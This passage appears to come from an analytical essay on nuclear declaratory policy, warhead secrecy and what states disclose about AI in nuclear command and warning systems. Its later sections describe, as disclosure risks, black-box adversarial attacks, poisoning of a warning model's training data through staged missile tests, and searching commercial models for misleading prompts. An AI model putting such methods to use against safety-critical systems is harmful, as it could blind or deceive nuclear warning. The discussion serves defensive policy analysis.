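The current American declaration appears in full only in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) dates that review, the last formal one, to late 2022 and reports that the Pentagon decided in 2026 to carry out a "nuclear strategy review" instead of another. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the new review on 5 August and confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same, according to the Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons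 Push* (2026). On 24 November two Democratic senators were still asking the defence secretary for a classified briefing on the new review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

Pakistan does not officially say when it would use nuclear weapons, and Israel does not confirm that it has them. Pakistan is open about having the weapons, which it tested in 1998, and it parades its missiles. In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the arsenal, outlined to two visiting Italian physicists when Pakistan would use them: if India conquered a large part of the country, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Pakistan has never made that list official, so the list neither binds it nor rules out nuclear use in other circumstances. Israel's silence spares its neighbours some pressure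 to acquire nuclear weapons of their own and spares Washington an argument about non-proliferation. It also means that Israel cannot explain when it would use its weapons.

A minister can easily loosen a doctrine without amending its text. In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, India's defence minister, said that India's policy had been no first use until then and that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances. The 2003 statement of that policy remains in force, but Pakistani planners now have to weigh it against his remark. North Korea, by contrast, put its doctrine into law. Kim Jong Un said the law made the country's nuclear status irreversible, so it was partly meant to signal to Washington that disarmament was no longer up for negotiation.

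### One sentence, several readers

Macron's speech had to satisfy European allies who wanted more from France and French parties that wanted to share nothing. He offered the allies "advanced deterrence", under which partners may join French nuclear exercises and France may temporarily deploy "elements of strategic forces" on their territory. Several newspapers took that last phrase to mean that France would station nuclear weapons abroad. Fayet, citing French officials, explains that it could cover sending Rafale aircraft with a nuclear weapon to an ally during a crisis, but not storing weapons there permanently. Macron told the French audience that France would not share the decision to use nuclear weapons, the planning or the definition of its vital interests. In the full text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), he also refuses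 to give any guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. Fayet thinks this may limit the offer's value to allies, though none had complained by April.

Three of the governments that accepted Macron's offer, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, belong to the group that asked the nuclear powers for warhead numbers three weeks later. Macron had announced in the same speech as the offer that France would stop giving those numbers. A government can consistently want protection from its ally and openness from every nuclear power, so whoever writes a doctrine cannot assume that even a single government wants only one thing.

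In his August preview, Colby came close to accepting that the United States and China are each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, which American governments have traditionally refused to do despite China's requests. He said of the two countries that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". NBC News reported that his review would also put less weight on limiting damage to the United States by striking enemy nuclear forces. If Washington publicly dropped that aim and changed its forces to match, it would address a real Chinese grievance. But a congressional staff member told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more out of line with President Trump's stated position.

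Colby's other theme was "credible", limited nuclear options for a regional war. These may reassure allies in Asia, because a president is more likely to carry out a small threat than a suicidal one. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear reductions, welcomed a retreat from damage limitation but argued that more tactical options would raise the risk of nuclear war. The effect in Beijing could be worse than Washington expects, because Cunningham and Fravel found doubts among Chinese strategists that any nuclear war could be kept limited.

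China's wording has the same problem. In the November 2025 white paper, Beijing describes its force as "lean and effective" and kept at the minimum level, which should calm an American reader. It also claims strategic early warning and "rapid response" capabilities. A Chinese officer could mean that the missiles would survive an attack, but an American officer could see a move towards launching on warning. The white paper does not make clear which reading is correct.

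### Precision and calculated ambiguity

A government can name the acts that would bring a nuclear response or leave them vague. Precision makes a threat easier to believe and makes a rival less likely to cross a line by mistake, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Critics long blamed Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, for the Korean War because he left South Korea outside the "defensive perimeter" he described in a January 1950 speech. Historians doubt that the speech mattered much to Stalin or Kim Il Sung, but officials still cite the episode as the standard warning against drawing a line in public.

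Calculated ambiguity is meant to make a rival more cautious by leaving it unsure which actions would cross the line. Macron has said that France has deliberately never defined its vital interests precisely. A cautious rival may underestimate what France would tolerate and hold back more than it needs to, which suits France. The drawback is that an ambitious rival may overestimate France's tolerance and discover its mistake only after war has begun.

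Russia has tried to do both at once. The 2020 text was the first in which Moscow consolidated its deterrence policy and released it publicly, as Bugos (2020), in *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, notes. The PISM's *Russian Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* (2020), from a Polish government-funded institute, describes the policy as previously secret and reads its publication mainly as a warning to NATO. Vladimir Putin signed the revision on the day Ukraine first fired American long-range missiles into Russia, in November 2024. Simon Saradzhyan, who compared the two versions clause by clause for Harvard's Belfer Center, found these changes the most significant:

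- In 2020 Russia reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". In 2024 the test became a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
- Russia added a condition: reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in a massive attack and crossed its border.
- Russia now treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both. This clause fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers closely.
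- In 2020 Russia regarded nuclear weapons "exclusively" as a means of deterrence. The 2024 text no longer has that word.

Russia defines neither "critical" nor "massive", so the list is less precise than it looks. The listed events only "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and the president decides. The doctrine also states that uncertainty about the scale, time and place of use is one of its principles. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists wondered why Moscow had not published one page declaring that the president could authorise the use of nuclear weapons whenever he thought it necessary.

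Even senior Russian officials paraphrase the doctrine in ways that do not match its text. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published a law-journal article on the doctrine. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026) reports that he argued the doctrine in effect permits a preventive nuclear strike when the existence of the state is in danger or Russia faces unacceptable damage. Digi24's *Medvedev flutură iar amenințarea nucleară*, a Romanian report on the same article, says he conceded that the doctrine does not directly provide for preventive use. The two reports can both be accurate. But "the existence of the state" was the test in 2020, and Moscow had replaced it two years before he wrote. Analysts should therefore be slow to treat an official's paraphrase as the policy, particularly when the official often makes nuclear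 threats.

The published text is an unreliable guide to Russia's policy on using nuclear weapons too. Dave Johnson's *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy* (2021) argues that Russia must have secret guidance for using them, and that the published principles should not be mistaken for it. Saradzhyan gives two reasons to agree. Russian war games practised nuclear responses to threats against territorial integrity years before the doctrine included them. And in late 2022 American intelligence reportedly put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine's counter-offensive at 50 per cent, although no Russian text published by then provided for it.

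When a doctrine sets broad conditions for nuclear use, each time a rival meets them without consequence, the next warning becomes a little easier to ignore. Since November 2024 Ukraine has repeatedly sent large waves of drones across the Russian border, and Medvedev maintains that Ukraine and NATO countries have already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. Russia has not carried one out, and Putin said in May 2025 that there had been no need. When the revised doctrine appeared, the retired Russian general Yevgeny Buzhinsky predicted that the West would not believe Russia would use nuclear weapons over acts the West considered insignificant. The White House dismissed the document that day, reporting no change in Russia's nuclear posture. The broad conditions probably did frighten some of the European public, the audience that the Harvard scholar Matthew Bunn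 thought Moscow had in mind.

### The commitment trap

A leader whose threats go unheeded may leave them unfulfilled, as Putin has so far, or may feel compelled to act. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued against calculated ambiguity in *The Commitment Trap* (2000) because of the second possibility.

In January 1991, before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons. Iraq burned the oil fields but did not use chemical weapons, and Iraqi officials later claimed that fear of a nuclear reply had stopped them. American officials concluded that ambiguity worked and made it their policy on chemical and biological weapons.

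Sagan accepted that a veiled nuclear threat may make a chemical attack less likely. But he argued that if the attack comes anyway, the threat gives the president a new reason to use a nuclear weapon, because not following through would make him look weak at home and unreliable abroad. He therefore recommended that the United States threaten an overwhelming conventional response.

The argument depends on the size of two effects. The risk of nuclear use is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the president answers it with nuclear weapons. Suppose that without any nuclear hint the chance of a chemical attack is 10 per cent and the chance of a nuclear answer is 5 per cent, so the overall risk is 0.5 per cent. If the hint halves the chance of an attack, to 5 per cent, but raises the chance of a nuclear answer to 20 per cent, the overall risk doubles to 1 per cent. The hint makes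 nuclear use less likely only if it cuts the chance of an attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a nuclear answer. Nobody can measure either effect in advance. A government that fears chemical attack more than nuclear use may knowingly accept a higher risk of nuclear use to make a chemical attack less likely.

Ambiguity is supposed to protect against the trap, since a leader who never specified a response can choose a mild one. Sagan thought this protection was weak because audiences would understand the implied threat. A precise doctrine can make the trap worse. India promises massive retaliation even if a nuclear weapon strikes only its troops, and Pakistan has developed a short-range missile, the Nasr, to use against an invading Indian army. If Pakistan fired one at an Indian tank column inside Pakistan, India's prime minister would have to either destroy Pakistani cities,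 probably losing Indian cities in return, or publicly abandon the doctrine.

Researchers can test part of the argument with survey experiments. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked 1,127 American adults about a crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to send troops and then did not. About 33 per cent disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about 16 points more disapproved of the one who made an empty threat. Tomz tested explicit threats of conventional force, whereas Sagan's claim concerns ambiguous nuclear threats. *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited* (2023), by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf, reports a survey experiment designed around that difference and is the most direct test of Sagan's claim.

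Such surveys can test only part of what he described. They can measure how citizens judge a president who backs down, but not the president's own fear for his reputation or what foreign governments would conclude, either of which might matter more in the hours after an attack. Respondents also do not face the casualty reports and conflicting advice that a president would. Their answers depend on the details of the scenario as well. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, and about half did when the nuclear weapon was twice as likely to succeed. A null result in one scenario might therefore not hold in another, and results from American voters reveal little about Russia or North Korea, whose leaders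 do not face the same electorate.

Leaders can also back away from a threat. In 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, he prepared air strikes, then accepted a Russian-backed deal to remove Syria's declared stockpile. His threat was conventional, so the case is only an analogy. Critics held the decision against him for years, which suggests that the consequences Sagan described are real but that a president may decide to accept them.

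### Whether to publish warhead numbers

A state can publish a detailed doctrine without giving any figures, or give figures and say little about doctrine. Its warhead total is one of the few facts about its arsenal that it can withhold, because satellites cannot easily count the warheads inside a missile.

The United States has repeatedly started and stopped publishing the size of its nuclear stockpile. In 2010 the Obama administration disclosed that the stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009, and the government then updated the figure annually until it reported 3,822 for September 2017. The first Trump administration stopped without giving a public reason. In October 2021 the Biden administration published the missing figures, ending with 3,750 for September 2020, and argued that openness helps non-proliferation and disarmament. It then declined to release further figures until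 July 2024, when it reported 3,748 for September 2023.

The later releases show that the first pause had hidden a net fall of 72 warheads in three years. Secrecy gave the United States little military advantage in that period, and it deprived Washington of the standing to press Beijing for numbers. Outsiders can estimate the American stockpile fairly well in any case, partly because earlier official figures gave them a baseline, though it gets older with each year without a release. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian summary of an estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, gives about 3,700 warheads for February 2026, of which about 1,770 are deployed.

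Britain became less open about its nuclear forces in its 2021 Integrated Review. The government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, abandoning its aim of no more than 180 by the mid-2020s, and announced that it would no longer give figures for its operational stockpile, deployed warheads or deployed missiles. The official reason was that ambiguity complicates a potential aggressor's calculations and makes a first strike less tempting. This argument has some merit for a country that keeps one missile submarine at sea at a time, since a rival that knew exactly how few warheads were aboard could plan its missile defences around the number. Critics replied that a P5 state was expanding its arsenal while asking other NPT members to trust its commitment to disarm. But Britain kept publishing the ceiling, which gives rivals and NPT members an upper limit without revealing what a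 submarine carries on a given day.

France has also withheld its warhead limit. In 2008 it declared that it would hold fewer than 300 warheads, and the current estimate is about 290, according to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026). Macron said in March 2026 that he was withholding the limit to cut short all speculation. This is an odd argument, since outsiders can now only speculate about the number. In the same speech he compared the explosive power aboard one French submarine to all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War. That comparison could frighten a rival but would not help it calculate French strength, as the limit would have.

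*Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the fuller case for the change, arguing that opacity restores a fear factor and makes a rival's calculations less certain. It compares the policy with Britain's in 2021. The French Ministry of Armed Forces defends the policy in a public brochure, *La dissuasion nucléaire française*. The ministry says France remains committed to "adequate" transparency about its doctrine, organisation, capabilities and modernisation, and still rejects an arms race or parity with other powers. The brochure also gives the number of missile submarines (four), the rule that at least one is always at sea, and the range of their missiles.

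Fayet sees both advantages and drawbacks in the decision. An increase of unknown size leaves a rival in doubt and gives France more room in any later arms-control negotiation. It also invites criticism from NPT members already angry about the lack of disarmament, and France gives up the moral advantage of being more open than Russia or China. Russia's foreign ministry objected within two days, though Russia publishes no total of its own.

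France has gained only limited uncertainty, because foreign analysts can work out roughly the most warheads its missiles could carry. Macron announced no extra submarines or aircraft, so the new warheads will have to go on existing types of missile, either as more warheads on each submarine missile or as additional air-launched cruise missiles. A cautious planner in Moscow will assume a number near the maximum, whether or not France has built that many. Paris may want this effect, but Russia could then cite the assumed figure to justify warheads of its own, and France would have no published number to counter it.

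## Deciding what to keep secret about AI in nuclear systems

A government can publish a ceiling on its warheads while keeping the exact total secret. Facts about AI are harder to disclose in part, because the detail that would reassure a rival may be the one it needs to defeat the system. Scholars have studied the same problem in arms inspections and secret weapons, and officials deciding what to disclose about AI can draw on that research.

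### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rivals that keep matching each other's arsenals could often reach the same balance for less money by agreeing not to build. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom do this because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help in a war, so states refuse to let them in. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

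In their model, state A wants to be sure that state B is not arming. B can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, and it can then secretly try to arm. An attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. Under a deal, B does not arm and A rewards it with better terms in their dispute, which A withdraws if it finds that B has cheated. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B has no reason to cheat if

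(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where S is the largest reward that A can afford to offer, and G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating and the right side its expected gain.

Suppose S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.05. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the expected gain from cheating is 0.25, and the deal holds as long as A detects at least 17 per cent of failed attempts. If B could arm faster, so that an attempt succeeded with probability 0.2, A would have to detect at least 44 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

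They also derive a maximum level of openness, the security requirement. The more A's inspectors learn about B's bases and weaknesses, the better A would do in a war, and at some point A would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If that point came at a detection rate of 30 per cent, A and B could make a deal when arming is slow but not when it is fast. If openness did not weaken B, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

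The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, because a state could quickly turn civilian factories and reservists to military use. Inspectors could have checked for this, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany after the First World War, but Britain resisted. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France that Britain was too weak to keep its promise of help against Germany.

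By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs but also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. High-level American officials still took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An analyst could make the same mistake about a government that refuses to discuss the software in a command post, when it may be protecting the codes, alert procedures and communication routes also kept there.

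Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since governments also rejected limits in the hope of winning.

In the model, agreement becomes harder when the banned item is small, quick to produce, similar to something permitted and close to other secrets. Software that could send a launch order without a person has all these features. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) similarly argues that limits on technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to agree when outsiders cannot tell the two versions apart and the technology runs through the whole economy. Inspectors would then have to see almost everything. A treaty under which inspectors check for AI in command systems therefore looks unlikely.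 But a state that discloses something voluntarily has an easier task than treaty negotiators, because it only has to gain more from the disclosure than it loses, even if cheating remains possible.

### When showing a secret capability pays

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term clandestine capabilities for weapons that lose their value once an enemy knows about them. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but if North Korea learned which flaw an American cyberattack on its missiles exploited, it could fix the flaw. Such a capability cannot deter anyone while it stays secret. A rival may not believe a mere claim to have it, but a demonstration may help the rival find a defence.

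Green and Long suggest that officials ask whether a capability is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic-warfare program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so secrecy was the obvious choice. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released American intercepts of the pilots' radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. Other means of listening existed, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. More generally, Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a capability that they could duplicate and that the rival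 may be unable to counter. Allison and Herzog, replying in *Correspondence* (2020), add the risk that the technology will spread.

A state can also reveal what a system does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Soviet intelligence learn that stealth aircraft existed but fed it false details about the technology. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020) recommends this division in general in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article. For example, a navy can convince its rivals that it can hit ships at a certain distance without publishing its missiles' guidance data.

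For AI, these questions make the choice clear in extreme cases. Software that predicts which pump in a missile silo will fail is neither unique nor something a rival could usefully counter, so a state loses almost nothing by describing it. A model that finds submarines in ocean-sensor data is both, so a state could lose a lot by describing it. Warning software is in between. Its owner wants the rival to believe that the software would detect a surprise attack in time for the attack to fail, and that it won't mistake a flock of birds for an attack, but the strongest evidence for either belief would show the rival how to fool the software.

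Deception is much riskier when a state is trying to reassure a rival. The false details about stealth did not weaken deterrence, because the aircraft could in fact evade radar. But a rival that caught a state lying about where it used AI would have good reason to disregard every later assurance.

The Soviet Union had a near-equivalent of the secret Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, the film from which Green and Long take their title. Perimeter, in service from 1985, could let a small crew in a protected bunker launch the surviving missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the crew lost contact with the leadership. Moscow did not announce it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later explained that it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful alarm if they trusted that retaliation would follow anyway. On that account, secrecy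 did not defeat Perimeter's purpose. But American planners could not know that the Soviet Union had a reason to wait, which they would have wanted to know in a crisis.

### Why a small nuclear force hides more

Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, explains the Chinese case for opacity in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). Wu argues that China has relied on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker cannot be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon. China creates this uncertainty mainly by hiding and moving its missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, the allies flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but no evidence showed that they had destroyed a single launcher.

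A country can hide the weaknesses of its nuclear force and still be vulnerable to attack. Chinese mobile missiles normally stayed in garrisons, travelled with service trucks and could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled Soviet attacks in 1984 and US attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu concludes that Chinese leaders have set a very low standard for deterrence. Secrecy helped them meet it, because rivals that could not see the weaknesses tended to assume that every deployed missile worked.

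In an invented example, a rival locates each launcher with probability 0.7 and destroys 90 per cent of those it locates. Each launcher then survives with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, so a state with 60 launchers can expect to keep about 22, and a state with 400 can expect to keep 148. If both states disclose something that raises the probability of location to 0.9, the chance of survival falls to 0.19, and the expected survivors fall to about 11 of 60 and 76 of 400.

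Both states lose about half of the launchers that would survive an attack, but the smaller state loses far more of its ability to retaliate. If each surviving launcher carries one warhead and the rival's missile defences can stop ten warheads, the number that get through falls from 12 to 1 for the small state and from 138 to 66 for the large one. The rival also needs fewer warheads to attack the smaller force. At two warheads for each launcher it has located, it needs 108 for the smaller force and 720 for the larger. Even if the rival located every launcher, the large state would keep 40, almost twice as many as the small state keeps with its secrecy intact.

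This helps explain why Washington and Moscow could exchange the geographic coordinates and site diagrams of their forces under the 1991 START treaty. Wu observes that outsiders can see American and Russian silos on Google Earth but not Chinese ones, and that Chinese officials believe disclosing the locations would endanger deterrence. The averages in the example also understate what a small state fears from software, because they treat each launcher's fate as independent. If a program chose the hiding places for the whole force and a rival learned its method, the rival might find all the launchers at once.

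The main objection to opacity is that a rival will plan for the worst. Wu partly acknowledges this in *How China Practices and Thinks about Nuclear Transparency*, reporting that China's limited openness has led some foreign scholars to overestimate its arsenal and therefore to oppose cuts in their own countries' forces. In 2011 a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber inferred from China's network of military tunnels that the country might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most specialists estimated a few hundred.

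A rival's overestimate of a small arsenal can cancel the benefit of secrecy. If the rival believes a small state has 180 launchers instead of 60 and buys enough satellites to raise its chance of locating each one to 0.9, the small state ends up with the same 11 surviving launchers as if it had disclosed everything. The small state's next response may frighten the rival further. Cunningham and Fravel warn that threats to the survival of China's weapons pressure China to build more of them or to adopt a posture such as launch on warning. So the case for opacity depends on how the rival responds, and it weakens as the small state's force grows. China's arsenal has grown since Wu wrote, which gives China more room to be open.

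### What a rival could do with each fact about AI

The table lists seven kinds of information about AI in nuclear systems, roughly from the least to the most sensitive. Both the reassurance and the harm from disclosing information depend on how out of date it is, and one can outlast the other.

| Information | What a rival could gain | What reassurance it gives | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
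| That the state uses AI in its nuclear forces | Almost nothing, since rivals assume it | Almost none, and it may alarm people | Years |
| Which function the AI performs | A list of systems worth attacking | A good deal, if the function is far from the launch decision | Until the state gives the software a new task |
| Who supplies it | A company to hack, employees to recruit, a commercial product to study | Little | Until the contract ends |
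| How the state tests it | Little from the procedure; from the test cases, the situations that testers left out | A good deal, if the testers can reject a model | The procedure lasts for years; a result lasts until the next update |
| How often it errs | Which weapons it is likely to miss, if the figures are broken down | A good deal about false alarms | Until the next update |
| Its data and sensors | What to blind, jam, imitate or corrupt; gaps in warning coverage | Some, if separate sensors check each other | Decades for satellites and radars |
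| Its architecture and learned parameters | The means to rehearse a deception in private | Little, since outsiders cannot tell from them how crews use the output | Until the next update, though weaknesses may carry over |

An AI system's function is usually the best thing to disclose. A statement such as "We use AI to schedule repairs on missile submarines" gives an attacker little useful information and addresses a rival's suspicion that a computer is choosing targets. The statement becomes misleading when the software takes on a new task, so the state then has to correct it.

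Knowledge of the model would help a rival most with deception. A country designing decoy warheads cannot normally find out whether they would fool a foreign warning system, because the other side does not disclose the system's output. With a copy of the model, its engineers could test thousands of designs in a laboratory. Secrecy does not protect the model completely. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for a commercial image classifier using only the classifier's outputs for images they submitted. They then altered images to fool the substitute, and the original misclassified 84 per cent of them. A rival cannot query a warning system in this way, which makes the attack harder, but similar models trained on similar data often share weaknesses.

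Data poisoning is the corruption of the examples from which a model learns. It is an unusual danger in missile warning because a state trains its software on recordings of other countries' missile tests, so its rival produces many of the examples. A rival that knew which recordings were in the training set, and how the engineers had labelled them, could stage tests with misleading flight paths or engine burns to teach the model to treat a dangerous pattern as routine. Engineers could guard against this by also training on simulations, but rivals would then have a reason to steal the simulations' assumptions.

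Facts about sensors stay dangerous for longer than facts about software. If a state reveals that its model relies heavily on two radars to track low-flying cruise missiles, the leak could help an attacker for twenty years, because updating the software does not move the radars. A published rule that a separate office must approve each new version remains reassuring through many updates, while the weaknesses found in any one test soon disappear. Officials choosing what to release can look for facts like this rule, whose reassurance outlasts the harm.

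Error rates need the most care, because detailed figures can help an attacker even when the overall figure is harmless. Suppose a warning model examines 10,000 heat sources a year and wrongly flags one in 1,000 as a missile, raising ten false alarms. If an independent radar mistakenly confirms one in 100 of those, a false alarm passes both checks about once in ten years. Publishing those totals could reassure a rival with little risk. But if the same model misses one intercontinental missile in 100 and one low-flying cruise missile in five, publishing those rates would show a rival the advantage of beginning an attack with cruise missiles.

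Even the total number of false alarms could help a rival. A very low rate suggests that the system also misses more real attacks, and a rival could try to exhaust the crews by provoking false alarms. These are smaller dangers, and a state could reduce them by publishing only a ceiling, such as "fewer than 20 a year".

Secrecy cannot hide AI's general weaknesses. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. A rival's engineers already know that a model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, so officials give nothing away by admitting it. The admission can still be useful if officials also describe the checks that catch such failures.

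### Where states now draw the line

Nuclear-armed states disclose a good deal about the first few rows of the table and almost nothing about the rest. Saalman's February 2026 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared what China, India and the United States have revealed. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, published an AI strategy in March 2024 that lists functions: designing and producing components, speeding up simulations, collecting inspection data for certification, and monitoring the stockpile as it ages. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that digital engineering could "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of the adoption had yet to happen.

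Chinese officials say less. Saalman found that China's 2017 national AI plan mentions nuclear matters only briefly, in connection with security at nuclear power stations. Unofficial sources contain much more detail. In 2020 a branch of the armed forces reportedly ordered an AI platform for early warning of cyberattacks, and other units bought software to merge satellite data. A state aerospace company began work in 2015 on deep learning that combines data from several radars. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles.

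China has a long record of unplanned disclosures of this kind. In 2010 a local newspaper in Guangdong reported that city leaders had greeted a newly arrived military unit, and Wu notes that foreign analysts already knew the unit's number belonged to a missile brigade. In 2014 an environmental agency's progress report listed an inspection for the DF-41 missile, whose existence no official body is thought to have confirmed before. The web page soon became unavailable. If a ministry refuses to discuss its AI, procurement notices and engineering journals may therefore have already revealed what the software does and who supplies it, without explaining how officers supervise it.

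India discloses less. A defence-ministry task force on AI mentioned nuclear warfare in 2018 without giving details, and a long official report on military AI from July 2022 does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. The clearest disclosure came in February 2025, when the head of a defence laboratory said the laboratory uses AI to streamline the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi.

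Saalman concludes that technical, media and industry reports allow a more even comparison of the three countries than official statements do. The comparison is more even in the number of reports, but their quality varies. Many entries in the survey describe what AI could add to a weapon or what analysts suspect, such as some form of automated decision aid on China's H-6N and H-20 bombers. Others concern aircraft that only fly alongside nuclear-capable ones. Counting entries could therefore make AI seem much more widely used in nuclear forces than the evidence shows. The survey lists no published error rate for a warning or command system in any of the three countries. The closest figure is a promotional claim that China's Jilin-1, a commercial satellite, identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision.

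Britain discloses even less than the table's first row describes. In February 2025 a peer asked what work was under way to integrate AI into nuclear command systems. The UK Ministry of Defence replied in *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a written parliamentary answer, that the government does not discuss detailed nuclear command and control. It promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor denies that there is any. In May the ministry said it was withholding details because they would "prejudice the capability". In March 2026 an MP asked about safeguards for AI on the submarines that are always at sea, and the ministry began its reply with the same sentences it had used ten months earlier.

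Britain depends on one submarine at sea, which is a good reason to hide that submarine's sensors, communications and patrol patterns but hardly justifies hiding whether the navy uses AI to plan maintenance in port. If the government refuses to disclose anything, neither a rival nor a British legislator can tell a dangerous secret from a trivial one.

Russia has stated a general principle about military AI but has not disclosed any functions that AI performs in its nuclear systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, and that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the decision to use force. Russia has been more forthcoming about Perimeter, its older automated system. In 2011 the commander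 of its missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on duty. A rival learned from this that a first strike on the leadership might fail, but not what sets the system in motion, which would matter most in a crisis.

### Private suppliers

Officials do not fully control these disclosures, because companies build much of the software and have their own reasons to talk about it. In January 2025, Saalman notes, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the American national laboratories would use its models, and that it would work with Microsoft to install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The announcement covered work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. The company C3 AI advertises its software for predicting faults in the F-35 fighter, one version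 of which can carry nuclear bombs.

Announcements like these identify the organizations involved but sometimes omit the more reassuring detail, which is what the work is for. A Chinese planner who reads that OpenAI is working with a nuclear weapons laboratory could take it for a step toward automated targeting. The government could prevent this by releasing, at the same time, a plain description of what the AI will be used for, and by specifying in the contract which facts the company may publish.

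In other cases a company has reason to hide its connection to military research. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had linked an experimental AI system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. Baidu denied any partnership with the researchers, and its shares in Hong Kong fell more than 11 per cent that day. Both the report and the denial could have been accurate, since anyone can connect to a public model without telling its maker. A government might therefore be unable to say truthfully that a given company's model isn't used in its military research.

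A rival can also learn more from a supplier's name when the model is commercial. A military program built for one command post exists in only a few copies. If an intelligence office uses a version of a model that the public can buy, a rival can buy that model too and search for prompts or documents that reliably mislead it. The military version may have different training and safeguards, so the results would not carry over exactly, but they would give the rival a starting point. A state may therefore sensibly disclose that a commercial model drafts intelligence summaries without disclosing which one.

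Suppliers can also change a model whenever they choose. If a company replaces the version behind a service, an official statement about how the model behaves may become false without any official knowing. A government that wants its disclosures to stay accurate has to require notice of changes or run a fixed version on its own computers.

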